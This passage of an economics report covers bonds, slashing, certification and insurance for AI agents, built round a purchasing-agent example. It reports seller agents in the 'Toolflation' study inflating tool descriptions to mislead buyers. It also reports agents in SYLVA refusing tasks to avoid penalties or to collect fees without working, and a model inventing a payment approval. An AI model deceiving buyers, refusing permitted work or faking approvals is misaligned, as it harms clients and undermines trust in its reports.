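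Ruan and Zhang's prototype uses stakes of about $0.38 for low-risk tasks, which deter attacks that would gain up to about $0.10. They say that the prototype provides no real deterrence, and that no stake of any size deters an attack that the checks cannot detect.

### Do stakes change how sellers behave?

The formulas assume that people respond to expected losses. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, using an experimental online market with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised product sales. They were interested in sellers that use generative AI agents to promise more than their products deliver. In one intervention, sellers could back a claim with money that they would lose if the claim proved false. These staked claims reduced deception in the market.

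This evidence supports the principle but doesn't help much with choosing the size of a bond. In an experiment, the organisers can know how good each product is and settle a claim at once. A certifier's claim about spending safeguards may stay unsettled for years, and the required bond grows quickly when proof is rare, as calculated above. Buyers can also judge the sellers' products by using them, which they can't do with spending safeguards.

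AI sellers seem to need some restraint on false claims. In the simulated tool market of *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents told only to compete rewrote their tools' descriptions until the descriptions promised more than the tools delivered. Every model tested as a seller did this, and the inflated descriptions attracted buyers. A bond gives an agent's owner a reason to prevent false claims, but when the agent makes them without being told to, the owner has to notice them first.

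*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) models a market where sellers can attach a warrant, a deposit that they lose if the product isn't as described. In theory, only honest sellers of good products do so, and they earn 16 units a round, against 9 in a market where buyers trust nobody. But they earn 16 only if the deposit doesn't come out of their production budget. If it does, they can make fewer goods and their profit shrinks towards 9. A small developer that has to choose between posting a bond and hiring an engineer faces the same problem.

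### Slashing for honest mistakes

In the worked example, careful developers lose little to wrongful slashing because the safeguards work well. An adjudicator who never took a careful developer's bond after a breach would reduce the required bond only from $444,444 to $400,000. With less effective safeguards, the required bond would be larger and careful developers would lose more through bad luck. If the safeguards cut the yearly breach risk only from 10% to 5%, the bond would have to be $800,000, and a careful developer would lose an average of $20,000 a year, as much as the safeguards cost.

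Some bonds are lost by accident, even where the rules are mechanical. Ethereum relies on computers called validators to confirm transactions, and a validator that signs two conflicting statements loses part of its deposit. In September 2025, about 40 validators lost roughly $1,300 each this way, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*. Boorghani's *Ethereum Rare Mass Slashing Event Linked To Operator Issues* traces one group of these penalties to routine maintenance at the staking company Ankr. These operators apparently did not break the rule for gain.

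Ethereum keeps penalties for isolated mistakes small with what eth2book's *Part 2* describes as a correlation penalty. A slashed validator pays a second penalty that grows with the total stake slashed in the 18 days before and after, so a mass violation, which could be an attack, can cost the maximum. This works less well for AI agents, because many careful developers may fail at once after a bad model update, and a correlation penalty would punish them as if they had colluded.

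Penalties also affect which tasks an agent will attempt. *SYLVA* (Zhao, 2026) describes a market for multi-step work in which an agent that gives a wrong answer can lose 8 to 25 times its fee for the step. An unsure agent can decline without penalty and collect 5% of the fee for having looked at the task. Zhao reasons that if "I don't know" costs as much as a wrong answer, a rational agent will always guess.

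The rule can also lead agents to refuse tasks they would probably get right. If every wrong answer leads to a slash, a penalty of 8 times the fee means an agent loses money on average by answering unless it is at least 89% sure of being right. With a penalty of 25 times the fee, it needs to be 96% sure. An agent that is 85% sure declines either way, though many clients would accept those odds. If clients report that agents refuse more and more ordinary tasks, the penalty is probably too high. Agents can also use refusals to earn money without doing the work, so the version of SYLVA that runs on a blockchain caps an agent's refusals at 40% of its calls after a short trial period.

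SYLVA also tries to slash only the agent that made the mistake. If four agents handle an invoice in turn and the customer rejects the result, punishing all four would drive away the three that did their jobs. Instead, at least three other agents repeat each disputed step with the exact input the original agent received. If one agent passed on a wrong tax figure, repeating its step exposes the error, and repeating a later step shows that the later agent handled the bad figure correctly. In Zhao's simulations and tests with a live model, this reduced wrongful penalties on specialists by a factor of roughly 7 to 11. The method depends on the repeating agents being right, because if they share a mistaken belief about a tax rule, they will outvote the one specialist that knows the rule.

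### Keeping small developers out

Ruan and Zhang admit that stakes like theirs favour operators with cheap capital, such as large institutions, and may concentrate the work among them. A large bond can also mislead clients, since it may only show that the developer is rich and can post a bond more easily than a poor one. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, treat the size of a liability bond as a signal of the deployer's confidence in its agent. This is partly right, since a careless developer in the worked example would lose ten times as much on average from the same bond as a careful one.

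Small developers could pool their money for a bond, as Ruan and Zhang suggest and *ECO/CPO-DAG* also suggests. Each member then puts up less, but shares the losses when another member cheats. A developer that supplies a tenth of a pooled bond bears only a tenth of the penalty for its own carelessness, unless the other members watch it or charge it afterwards. The same problem arises when an insurer posts the bond for a fee.

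*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes capping the total penalties that an agent may have outstanding across all its contracts, instead of enlarging its bond. The agent undergoes three kinds of test, and its weakest result determines the cap, which falls as the tests get older. For a client of the purchasing agent, the equivalent is a spending limit that rises only after a successful inspection. This limit would reduce what the client can lose and what a thief can steal, but the developer would still save $20,000 by neglecting the safeguards, so the bond needed to prevent neglect would stay the same size.

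In return for the bond, Chandra and colleagues would also cap the legal liability of a deployer that stays within agreed limits. If that cap were only $40,000, the same as the bond, the client would bear $460,000 of a $500,000 breach. The developer would still keep its safeguards on if inspections worked as assumed. If they didn't, it might turn them off, and the client would have given up its right to sue for the remaining $460,000.

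### One deposit behind many promises

A developer with ten clients might pledge the same money to all of them. Suppose each client's safeguards cost $20,000, so that dropping them all saves $200,000, and that the developer forfeits the entire shared bond if any client proves a breach. If breaches hit clients independently, the yearly chance of at least one proved breach is about 40% without safeguards and 5% with them. A shared bond of about $568,000 then deters the developer, far less than ten separate bonds of $444,444 each. But if one faulty update causes a breach at every client at once, and the clients all succeed or all fail to prove it, the chances are 5% and 0.5%, the same as for a single client, and the shared bond would have to be about $4.4 million.

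Sharing one deposit among clients weakens compensation more than deterrence. Ten simultaneous breaches would cause $5 million of losses, and the clients would have to divide that deposit. Recourse's bond ran short in a similar way when too many failures happened at once.

Blockchain developers have tried sharing deposits on a large scale. On the platform EigenLayer, people who have already locked up money to secure Ethereum can pledge it again to secure other services, which is called restaking. *Robust Restaking Networks* (2024) gives a safety condition for such systems. For every group of operators that could attack some set of services, the group's total stake must exceed the total profit from the attack by a safety margin. Without a margin, an accidental loss of stake can make an attack profitable, and the resulting penalties, called slashing, remove more stake and can make further attacks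 profitable. *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) notes that this can continue until the whole network is slashed.

When services share a bond, the stake a small service needs also depends on the large ones. If attacking one service earns 1 unit and attacking another earns 1,000, an operator who secures both can attack them together. To keep the same safety margin, the small service may need about 1,000 times the stake it would need alone. A client should therefore ask what else a developer's bond guarantees, and how much someone could gain by breaking all of those promises at once.

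EigenLayer has a short record of penalties. Its main network opened in 2024, but according to CryptoNewz (2025) it had no slashing until 17 April 2025, when people had more than $7 billion restaked on it. Until then, operators' deposits could not be taken for misconduct towards the services they were supposed to protect. After that date, each service still had to opt in to slashing, as EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* explains, and operators had to accept its conditions. The Defiant's *EigenLayer Activates Mainnet Slashing on April 17* reports that one service, mev-commit, left slashing off at the start. It is hard to find a well-documented case since then of a service taking an operator's deposit for cheating. That could mean that the threat of slashing works, that few services have switched it on or that nobody is checking.

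### Losing the deposit by accident

The program or company that holds a bond can lose it. In January 2026, an attacker took 8,535 ether, worth about $26.6 million, from Truebit, a protocol for outsourcing computations. CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis* attributes the theft to an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the program to store and wraps round to a small one. The attacker ordered so many Truebit tokens that the program calculated a price of zero, then sold the tokens back for ether. According to Halborn, a security firm, the contract was five years old and its source code was not public.

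The stolen money was the reserve backing Truebit's token, not participants' bonds. But a bond contract holds money in the same kind of program and could fail the same way. The theft would also have hurt anyone who had posted a bond in Truebit's token, because the token lost the reserve that gave it value. A bond in the scheme's own token tends to lose value when the scheme is in trouble, so dollars or government debt are safer.

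Complex penalty rules create more opportunities for error. In a post on the security firm Sigma Prime's website, EllipticPoint describes an edge case in EigenLayer's slashing calculation that affects how much of a deposit its owner can withdraw. Designers can reduce the risk by publishing the code, paying for independent reviews and splitting the bonds among several contracts, or avoid such errors by using an ordinary escrow account.

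### Who should receive a slashed bond

The developer loses the same amount whether the scheme burns (destroys) the forfeited money or gives it to someone, but the choice changes what everyone else does.

| Who gets the money | Who gains a reason to prove failures | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No one | The injured client gets nothing |
| The injured client | The client | The client may profit from a loss or provoke one |
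| The challenger | Anyone who can find a failure | False accusations, and developers who challenge themselves to get the money back |
| The scheme's own treasury | The people who run the scheme | They may slash too readily |

Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) argues against proposals to burn the bond in ERC-8183, a draft standard for jobs between agents. Moonbeam wants the money to go to the harmed party, up to the amount of damage that an adjudicator finds. Buyers could then judge an unknown seller by its guarantee, and nobody would profit from being harmed. Moonbeam has an interest in this conclusion because it is developing a guarantee service for agent commerce, which it had not yet launched.

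Capping the client's payment at its loss is sensible when the breach is small. If the purchasing agent wasted $50,000 and the client received the full $444,444, the client would have a good reason to let the agent go wrong. The scheme can burn the other $394,444. It should not return that money to the developer, because the bond is large enough to deter a breach only if the developer loses all of it.

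The cap also creates a problem for the cheaper kind of bond. If an inspector finds the safeguards switched off before any breach, there is no damage, so under Moonbeam's rule the developer would pay nothing. The $40,000 bond works only if the developer loses it even when there is no damage. Part of the money can reward whoever found the fault, which makes detection more likely. Burning the rest keeps the developer from recovering the whole sum by having a friend report the fault.

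Paying slashed stakes to the treasury can distort decisions about slashing. Ruan and Zhang split slashed stakes equally between their market's treasury and an insurance pool, and the treasury also pays the people who decide disputes. In their example of a mature market, slashing provides about $31,000 of the treasury's $51,000 monthly income, and the treasury still runs a deficit of about $48,000. SYLVA avoids this problem by using the slashed stake to refund the caller and pay the agents that repeated the work. EigenLayer lets each service decide whether to burn or redistribute slashed stakes, according to BlockEden.xyz's *EigenLayer's $16B Restaking Trap* (2026).

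Moonbeam also quotes a participant in the ERC-8183 discussion who counted twelve requests for a ruling across 96,475 registered agents, and concludes that people skip optional checks. Most of these agents may be inactive, since Xiong and colleagues found that few registered agents declare a live service. But a client who gets nothing from a slashed bond has little reason to ask for a ruling, and fewer requests mean a lower chance of proof, on which the size of the bond depends.

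## Pricing insurance for a certified agent

A developer that can't lock up $444,444 may still be able to afford a yearly insurance premium. If the developer of the purchasing agent buys a policy that pays the client $500,000 after any breach, the client's compensation no longer depends on how much money the developer has. Whether the developer keeps its safeguards on depends on how the insurer sets the premium.

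### What goes into a premium

An insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its chance. In the example this is $5,000 a year with safeguards and $50,000 without. Economists call a premium equal to the expected loss fair, but an insurer has to charge more than this to pay staff, investigate claims and earn a profit. If these take a fifth of every premium, the prices become $6,250 and $62,500.

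Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give a fuller formula for AI agents. They multiply the likely cost of an incident by its probability and by how much the customer uses the agent. They then adjust for the system's design, the industry and the chance that many customers suffer losses at once, and divide by one minus the profit margin. They prefer to measure use directly rather than guess it from company size. A client whose agent places 10,000 orders a month gives fraudsters more openings than one whose agent places 100.

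Insurers also charge for uncertainty. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) add a share of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases to the expected loss. For a single careful developer, that average is $100,000, because only one in five of those cases involves a breach. For a careless one, it is $500,000. Adding 30% of these averages, one of the settings they test, would raise the premiums to $35,000 and $200,000 respectively.

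An insurer with many customers needs a much smaller margin, because breaches at separate clients rarely all come in the same year. If it covers 1,000 careful developers, it expects ten breaches a year and, on average, about 17 in the worst 5% of years. The seven extra breaches cost $3.5 million, or $3,500 per policy, compared with $95,000 for an insurer with only one policy. Pooling can therefore make insurance cheaper than a bond, but only if the breaches are independent.

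### One price for careful and careless developers

To keep the example simple, the premiums from here on are fair. If half the developers have safeguards and the insurer can't tell which, it has to charge everyone $27,500. A developer that switches its safeguards off saves $20,000 and pays the same premium. Because the insurer now bears the loss, the developer has no financial reason to prevent it, a problem known as moral hazard. The policy weakens the incentive most for developers that would otherwise have had to compensate the client themselves, since spending $20,000 on safeguards would have saved them $45,000 in losses.

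Adverse selection can raise the price further. A careful developer would pay $27,500 for cover that is worth $5,000 on average, so it may go without insurance. Once only a quarter of the customers are careful, the break-even price is $38,750, and once all the careful ones have left it is $50,000. Clients can stop careful developers from leaving by refusing to deal with anyone uninsured. But a careful developer that has to pay $27,500 whether or not it takes care would save money by becoming careless.

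Xu and colleagues simulated this process with four types of customer, from firms whose agents only read documents to firms whose agents handle money. When all of them paid one price for the same AI product, the low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, and the financial firms received a subsidy of up to $55,000. The low-risk customers left, and the price rose towards the cost of covering the financial firms. The dollar amounts come from assumed scenarios, and Xu and colleagues say that the results can be used to rank pricing methods but not to set real rates.

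### How large a discount has to be

Insurers often give discounts for safeguards. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, and anaesthetists who adopted recommended practices got 15% to 25% off their malpractice cover.

In the example, a 40% discount on $27,500 saves a careful developer $11,000, which is less than the safeguards cost. The discount would have to be about 73% to cover them. If half the insurer's customers get the 40% discount, the insurer has to raise the full price to $34,375 to break even. The careful developer then saves $13,750, which is still not enough. A discount doesn't have to cover all of a nuclear operator's safety spending, because the operator would lose its own plant in a serious accident, but the purchasing agent's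 developer loses very little of its own when a client's money disappears.

If the insurer could tell the two kinds of developer apart, it could charge $5,000 and $50,000, and safeguards would pay for themselves twice over. A certificate could provide this information, but its value to the insurer depends on how many careless developers get one. Suppose every careful developer passes the certifier's test and so do half of the careless ones. The result depends on where the market starts:

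| | Nearly all developers careful | Half of developers careful |
|---|---|---|
| Fair price with a certificate | about $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Fair price without a certificate | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Average price a careless developer pays | $27,500 | $35,000 |
| Extra cost of being careless | $22,500 | $15,000 |
| Does a $20,000 safeguard pay? | Yes | No |

Safeguards start to pay for developers when 80% of the market is careful, at which point the certified price is $10,000. The same test can therefore keep a careful market careful but fail to improve a careless one. A stricter test that caught at least 62% of careless developers would make safeguards pay even in a market where only half of developers are careful.

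Without a certificate, the insurer could set prices from each developer's claims record, but this works slowly when breaches are rare. After one clean year, the insurer should cut the price for a developer from the mixed group by only about $1,100, since most careless developers also have a clean year. After a breach, it should charge about $45,900. But carelessness raises the yearly chance of a breach by only 9 percentage points, so the higher price would have to last more than eleven years to outweigh what a developer saves by dropping the safeguards.

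Trout and colleagues doubt that claims records can keep up with AI, since the length of tasks an agent can finish alone is doubling about every four months. They recommend tests instead. Performance evaluations estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary use, and red teaming, in which testers attack the agent, shows how bad a failure can get. But such tests can't measure the example's probabilities directly. If the agent makes 10,000 payments a year, a 1% yearly chance of a breach is about one breach in a million payments, and a 10% chance is about one in 100,000. A thousand simulated payments would almost certainly produce no breach for either developer. Testers learn more by presenting the agent with a fake supplier and seeing whether the check stops the payment.

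Insurers have priced rare accidents with little data before. According to Trout and colleagues, American nuclear insurers, who employed engineers to inspect the plants, put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 reactor-years. A government report of the time had estimated one in 20,000. A later study found the insurers' estimate to be roughly right.

### Deductibles and exclusions

A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. If clients can prove every breach, the deductible has to be at least $222,222 to keep the developer careful, for the same reason the bond does. A developer without $222,222 can't pay the deductible either, and an insurer that doubts it will be paid has to collect the money in advance, which makes the deductible a bond again.

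Insurers also use deductibles to sort customers. A careful developer expects to pay a deductible rarely, so it should prefer a cheap policy with a large one, while a careless developer should prefer full cover. The economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analysed menus of policies like this in the 1970s. The sorting fails in the example, where a policy with a $200,000 deductible, priced for careful developers, would cost $3,000. A careless developer that bought it would pay an average of $23,000 a year in premium and deductibles, less than half the $50,000 it would pay for full cover. It would choose full cover only if it were very worried about a large bill.

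An exclusion is a kind of loss that the insurer won't pay for, and the obvious one here is any breach that happens while the safeguards are off. This gives a rich developer a strong reason to keep them on, since it would otherwise face the $500,000 loss alone. But a developer with only $100,000 would lose an average of $10,000 a year by switching them off, half of what it would save. The client also gets nothing from the insurer if the safeguards were off and the certificate was therefore false.

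The insurer could instead pay the client first and then reclaim the money from the developer, as compulsory motor insurers do in many countries when a driver broke the policy's terms. The insurer would then lose money if the developer couldn't repay, so it would have a reason to inspect. But a client that expects to get all its money back may check its invoices less carefully. A small deductible would give the client a reason to keep checking them.

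### An insurer that posts the bond

In "Insured Agents", Hu and Chen propose a design in which an insurer posts the agent's bond. The policy sets the amount of cover, the deductible, the exclusions, the accepted evidence, the deadlines and how disputes are settled. The user can ask for proof of the policy before hiring the agent. The insurer can read the agent's private logs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that outsiders can't read. This would help the insurer check whether the safeguards ran, which otherwise only the developer can see, though Hu and Chen note that attackers can sometimes extract data from such hardware.

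They model a single transaction as a game with four steps:

1. The agent behaves honestly or misbehaves. Misbehaviour gains it an amount G and costs the user a loss L.
2. The user files a claim or does nothing.
3. The insurer reads the logs, then pays the claim or denies it.
4. After a denial, the user drops the claim or escalates it. If it escalates, both sides post a bond B, and the verifier decides for a fee F.

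Hu and Chen prove that honest behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour, if three conditions hold. "Access to justice" requires 2L + B > F. Solvency requires the insurer's stake to be at least L. Deterrence requires the agent's deductible plus the value of its future business to exceed G.

The proof works backwards from the last step. A user with a valid claim escalates if doing so is better than accepting the loss, which the access condition is meant to guarantee. A user with an invalid claim drops it, because escalating would mean losing the bond and the fee. The insurer pays valid claims because, if it denied one, it would still have to cover the loss, and would also pay the bond and the fee and damage its reputation. It denies invalid claims because nobody will escalate them. The agent expects every valid claim to succeed, so it would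 lose the deductible and future business if it misbehaved. By the deterrence condition, these are worth more than the gain from misbehaving.

### Where the proof breaks down

The access condition contains a mistake. Hu and Chen value a successful escalation at L + B − F, which counts the compensation as profit, though it only repays the L the user had already lost. They also write that the losing side pays the verifier's fee, yet this formula subtracts the fee from the winning user's payoff. If the winner pays, the condition should be L + B > F. If the loser pays, a user with a valid claim always gains by escalating, so no condition is needed.

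The mistake hardly matters for a $500,000 breach, but it does for small claims, which agents may produce in large numbers. Suppose the loss is $100, the bond is $50 and the fee is $200. The printed condition holds, since $250 exceeds $200. But if the winner pays the fee, a user who escalates and wins loses $150 overall, while one who drops the claim loses only $100. The user would do better to drop the claim, so it would go unpaid, contrary to the proof.

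The assumption that the verifier never errs matters more. Suppose each side posts a $10,000 bond, the loser forfeits its bond to the winner and pays a $5,000 fee, and the insurer ignores its reputation and the deductible. Denying a valid $500,000 claim then costs the insurer $515,000 if the verifier gets the case right, and earns it $10,000 if the verifier gets it wrong. If the verifier errs in more than about 3% of such cases, the insurer does better by denying the claim than by paying it. Bonds of $100,000 would raise that threshold to about 15%, but many users couldn't post one.

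The deterrence condition assumes that misbehaviour always harms the user and is always discovered. Neither is true of the purchasing agent, which can run without safeguards for years before a breach occurs, if one occurs at all. The condition as printed implies that a deductible just over $20,000 would deter the developer. But if the developer pays the deductible only after a breach, dropping the safeguards costs it an average of about $1,800 a year and saves it $20,000.

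Hu and Chen expect insurers to set the premium according to the agent's code, history and safeguards, but none of the game's payoffs includes it. The proof therefore doesn't show whether insurers would sell these policies or whether careful agents would buy them. An insurer that locked up a separate $500,000 for each agent would also face the capital cost that made bonds so expensive. Sharing one reserve among many agents would tie up less capital, but the insurer might then fail the solvency condition when several claims arrived together.

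Hu and Chen also suggest stacking insurers. One would specialise in the language model and another in payment rules, such as a ban on transfers above a set amount. A master insurer would post the final bond, at a lower price for agents that hold certificates from both. This divides the work sensibly, but the master insurer, like a client, relies on certificates that it didn't check. The scheme is safer if each specialist also has its own stake behind what it certified.

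### Pricing from the agent's own record

Xu and colleagues propose to price each task from the agent's trace, which is the log of its tool calls and messages. Their program sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing or making a payment, and scores it on five properties, including whether it can be undone and how much damage it could do. An irreversible payment to a new supplier would score high, and reading a catalogue would score about zero. The program combines the scores with the customer's assets, the deductible and the cover limit to estimate the expected claim.

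In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, pricing by product alone missed the expected claim by an average of $17,700, while trace pricing missed it by $569. The comparison favors trace pricing because the "true" claims came from written rules that use the same trace scores and customer data as the price. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 rule-based labels they reviewed, which supports the rules but doesn't show that the dollar amounts are right. In a tougher test on 5,000 runs by coding agents, the trace score identified the riskier of two runs about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

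Accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses in the simulation because its customers could not become more careful when their premiums rose. In the purchasing example they could, so price matters more there. Stopping risky actions before they happened did reduce large losses. On 1,000 real coding runs, the program sent 18.8% of tasks for review and cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction by checking 51.3% of tasks.

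Xu and colleagues also show why an insurer should want a narrow certificate. To learn how traces relate to losses, the insurer needs enough past runs of a similar kind, and it needs more of them when the agent can do a wider variety of things. An agent that only buys supplies, within fixed permissions, can build up that history. They argue that a general-purpose agent can't, so insurers should cover defined roles instead of whole agents. Premiums still lag behind changes to an agent because they depend on finished runs. If the developer changes the model in March, the insurer will at first be setting premiums from February traces of what is now a different agent.

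### What insurers sell in 2026

Most insurance cover for AI agents is unintended. A firm's ordinary cyber or liability policy may not mention AI but still pay when an agent causes a loss. Insurers call this silent coverage, and Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that it accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk in March 2026. The figure is probably rough, as they also quote a warning that insurers "have no data" on their AI risks. An insurer that doesn't know its customer uses a purchasing agent charges the same premium whether or not the agent is safe.

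Insurers may also be too relaxed about these risks. In one survey Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Many insurers are now removing AI from ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, filed forms effective from January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and other companies filed their own, and US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. The standard definition includes any machine-learning system that can create content, so the same exclusion applies to a tool that drafts emails and an agent that spends money.

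Some firms sell explicit AI cover, either as an addition to a cyber policy or as a separate policy with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe these products as expensive, scarce and often narrow, with limits far below what the largest companies will need. They believe that cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers build eight things together:

| Component | What it could mean for the purchasing agent |
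|---|---|
| Incident data | Insurers pool reports of agents that overspent, including near misses |
| Accumulation models | They estimate how many insured agents one bad update could hit |
| Standards | A certifier tests order limits and supplier checks against agreed rules |
| Contract design | The policy defines a breach and lists the exclusions |
| Risk selection | The underwriter asks what the agent can pay without human approval |
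| Pricing | Test results and the number of orders set the premium |
| Monitoring | The insurer finds out when someone changes the model or turns off a check |
| Claims management | An adjuster uses the logs to work out why a payment went through |

Insurers often refuse to cover failures of the underlying model, because one such failure could affect thousands of customers. Suppose the purchasing agent pays a fake invoice. The insurer owes $500,000 if the developer had set up the supplier check badly, but nothing if the model invented an approval. Trout and colleagues say that adjusters may have to rerun the prompts on the bare model to find the cause, which they can do only if the developer kept the right logs. Without those logs, the parties will argue about which failure caused the loss, and both failures may have contributed.

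### AIUC-1 and the certifier that sells insurance

AIUC writes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and also sells insurance for them. An agent must pass third-party tests to be certified, and testing continues every quarter. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. To limit false statements by an agent, AIUC-1 prescribes specific measures, such as filters that check answers against their sources, while ISO 42001 only requires an organisation to define and document its own checks. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, and ISO 42001 probably changes about every five years. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC, which they disclose. AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the models or cloud computing, so an agent could keep its certificate after a supplier's change alters how it behaves.

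A company that writes the test and also sells the insurance that developers can buy if they pass has an obvious conflict of interest, because an easy test brings in more customers. Credit-rating agencies face the same temptation when borrowers pay them. The best defence is that an insurer pays for its own mistakes. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have money at stake in the result, unlike most firms that assess AI. In the example, an insurer that charges a careless developer the price meant for careful ones loses an average of $45,000 a year.

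That defence depends on who pays the claims. Some specialist sellers of AI cover are managing general agents, which write policies with another insurer's money in return for a commission. A seller that kept a fifth of each $6,250 premium would earn $1,250 from a careless developer, and the insurer would pay for the breach. It would take the insurer years to notice, because with 100 certified developers it should expect one breach a year if all of them are careful and about two if ten are careless. A client can ask the certifier what share of each claim it pays.

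Sherlock earlier combined auditing and insurance for smart contracts. After an attacker drained the lending service Euler in March 2023, Sherlock reportedly accepted a claim of several million dollars over code that its own reviewer had checked. The money came from a pool funded by outside investors in return for interest, who therefore bore much of the loss although they hadn't done the audit. The pool had also reportedly lost millions in late 2022, when a trading firm defaulted on a loan unrelated to the insured code. That left less money for claims, so clients also have reason to ask how an insurer invests its reserve.

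### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers a similar risk and has existed for decades. The market is still small, with premiums of about $16 billion a year worldwide, and insurers pass on about half of that to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. Trout and colleagues report that insured firms' policies pay for only 28% of the losses in an average breach.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that most scholars doubt cyber insurance has made firms more secure, but they point out that some insurers do much better than others. In 2019, the share of premiums paid out in claims differed by 53 percentage points between the best and worst quarter of large cyber insurers. The gap widened to 74 points in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues credit the better insurers' checks and advice for the difference. They also cite a German survey in which losses at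 insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%.

Neither comparison settles whether insurance improves security. An insurer that picks safe customers will pay fewer claims even if it never improves anyone's security, and the firms it turns away will still get hacked. The German firms that bought cover may have been more careful to begin with. Selection is still useful to a client choosing an agent, who only needs the insurer to tell careful developers from careless ones.

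Competition can lead insurers to relax their security requirements, because when cover is cheap and plentiful, a firm that dislikes one insurer's requirements can go to another. Trout and colleagues think that if insurers had agreed on minimum requirements, they could have spread basic measures such as a second login step much earlier and reduced the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021. Insurance can also encourage crime, because attackers know that an insured victim is better able to pay a ransom.

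According to research cited by Trout and colleagues, some insurers have also helped customers hide the results of investigations because a frank report could be used in court. The same could happen after an agent's breach, so that the developer and its insurer would learn that the safeguards had been off but the certifier and other clients wouldn't.

The outcome was better in anaesthesia. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers began sharing confidential claims with the anaesthetists' professional society, which used them to find out what was going wrong and recommend safer practices. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Medicine and equipment also improved in those years, so the claims project can't account for the whole drop, but Trout and colleagues say many people regard it as a major cause.

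### When many agents fail together

Pooling only works if losses are mostly independent. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply more than 80% of the model market for businesses, so a fault in one company's model could affect agents at thousands of firms on the same day. In 2025, for example, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change about a week later after users complained that it flattered them. A purchasing agent that became too agreeable might accept a supplier's excuses more readily.

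Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 careful clients who all use the same model. Each still has a 1% chance of a breach a year, but half of that risk now comes from a single fault that would hit all of them. Claims still average $5,000 per policy a year, but about once in 200 years the fault would cost the insurer $500 million, or 100 years of fair premiums.

Adding customers doesn't fix this. With independent breaches, the standard deviation of the average claim, which measures how far it typically strays from $5,000 in a year, falls from about $50,000 for one policy to $1,600 for 1,000 policies, and keeps falling as the insurer grows. With the shared fault, it can't fall below about $35,000 per policy, according to a formula from Xu and colleagues, however many customers there are. An insurer can limit the damage only by capping its cover, buying reinsurance, excluding such faults or insuring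 agents that use different models.

Agents share other weaknesses besides their model suppliers. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that agents run on. An attack that works on one model may work on others, and a court ruling can make thousands of developers liable at once. Agents could also trigger failures in one another, as trading programs have done in sudden stock market crashes. Trout and colleagues think that fewer than fifty people in the world study such group failures full-time.

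Many developers keep a backup model from another supplier, so that an outage at one company doesn't stop their agents. But the backup is a different configuration, and a certificate for the agent running on Claude may not cover it running on GPT. The certifier would have to test both. Safeguards outside the model reduce the risk more. If ordinary software caps every order at $5,000, a model that makes a mistake can't exceed the cap, whichever company made it.

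A shared fault can also lead to a dispute over how many insured events occurred. Suppose the developer's policy pays up to $500,000 per event, and one bad update leads to breaches at ten clients. If the update counts as one event, the insurer owes at most $500,000 in total, but if each breach counts separately, it could owe up to $5 million. A similar dispute over whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two involved billions of dollars. Trout and colleagues recommend that AI insurance policies state which losses count as one event, such as all those caused by the same faulty dataset.

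### Catastrophe bonds for AI

For disasters too large for ordinary insurers, some people propose catastrophe bonds. Unlike the bonds that developers post, these are funded by investors, who receive interest and lose some or all of their money if a stated disaster happens. If it doesn't, they get the money back. Investors hand over the money at the start, so the payout doesn't depend on an insurer's ability to pay.

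Investors demand more interest on a catastrophe bond when they think a disaster is likely, so the bond's price could also show what the market believes about extreme AI risks. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil have proposed such bonds for AI. Trout and colleagues, who include Weil, doubt that the price would show much, because AI companies know far more about their own systems than investors do. The investors would still need someone to inspect the systems and estimate the risk. Locking up the full payout is also expensive, and catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. A company that issued one wouldn't lose its own money after a disaster, so the bond would encourage care only if safer companies could borrow at lower rates.

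For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues suggest that companies training the most powerful models use an arrangement similar to the American one for nuclear power. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear companies together cover about $13 billion more, and the government backs them. Firms that build agents on the most powerful models would mostly buy ordinary policies.

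### Signs of a badly priced policy

A client can check whether an insurer's price reflects an agent's safeguards by asking for two quotes, one with the safeguards and one without. If the difference is less than the safeguards cost, the policy doesn't give the operator enough financial reason to keep them on. If the quotes are the same, the insurer probably hasn't assessed the safeguards. An insurer that asks for the certificate but never checks which model the agent now runs may be basing its price on a model the agent no longer uses.

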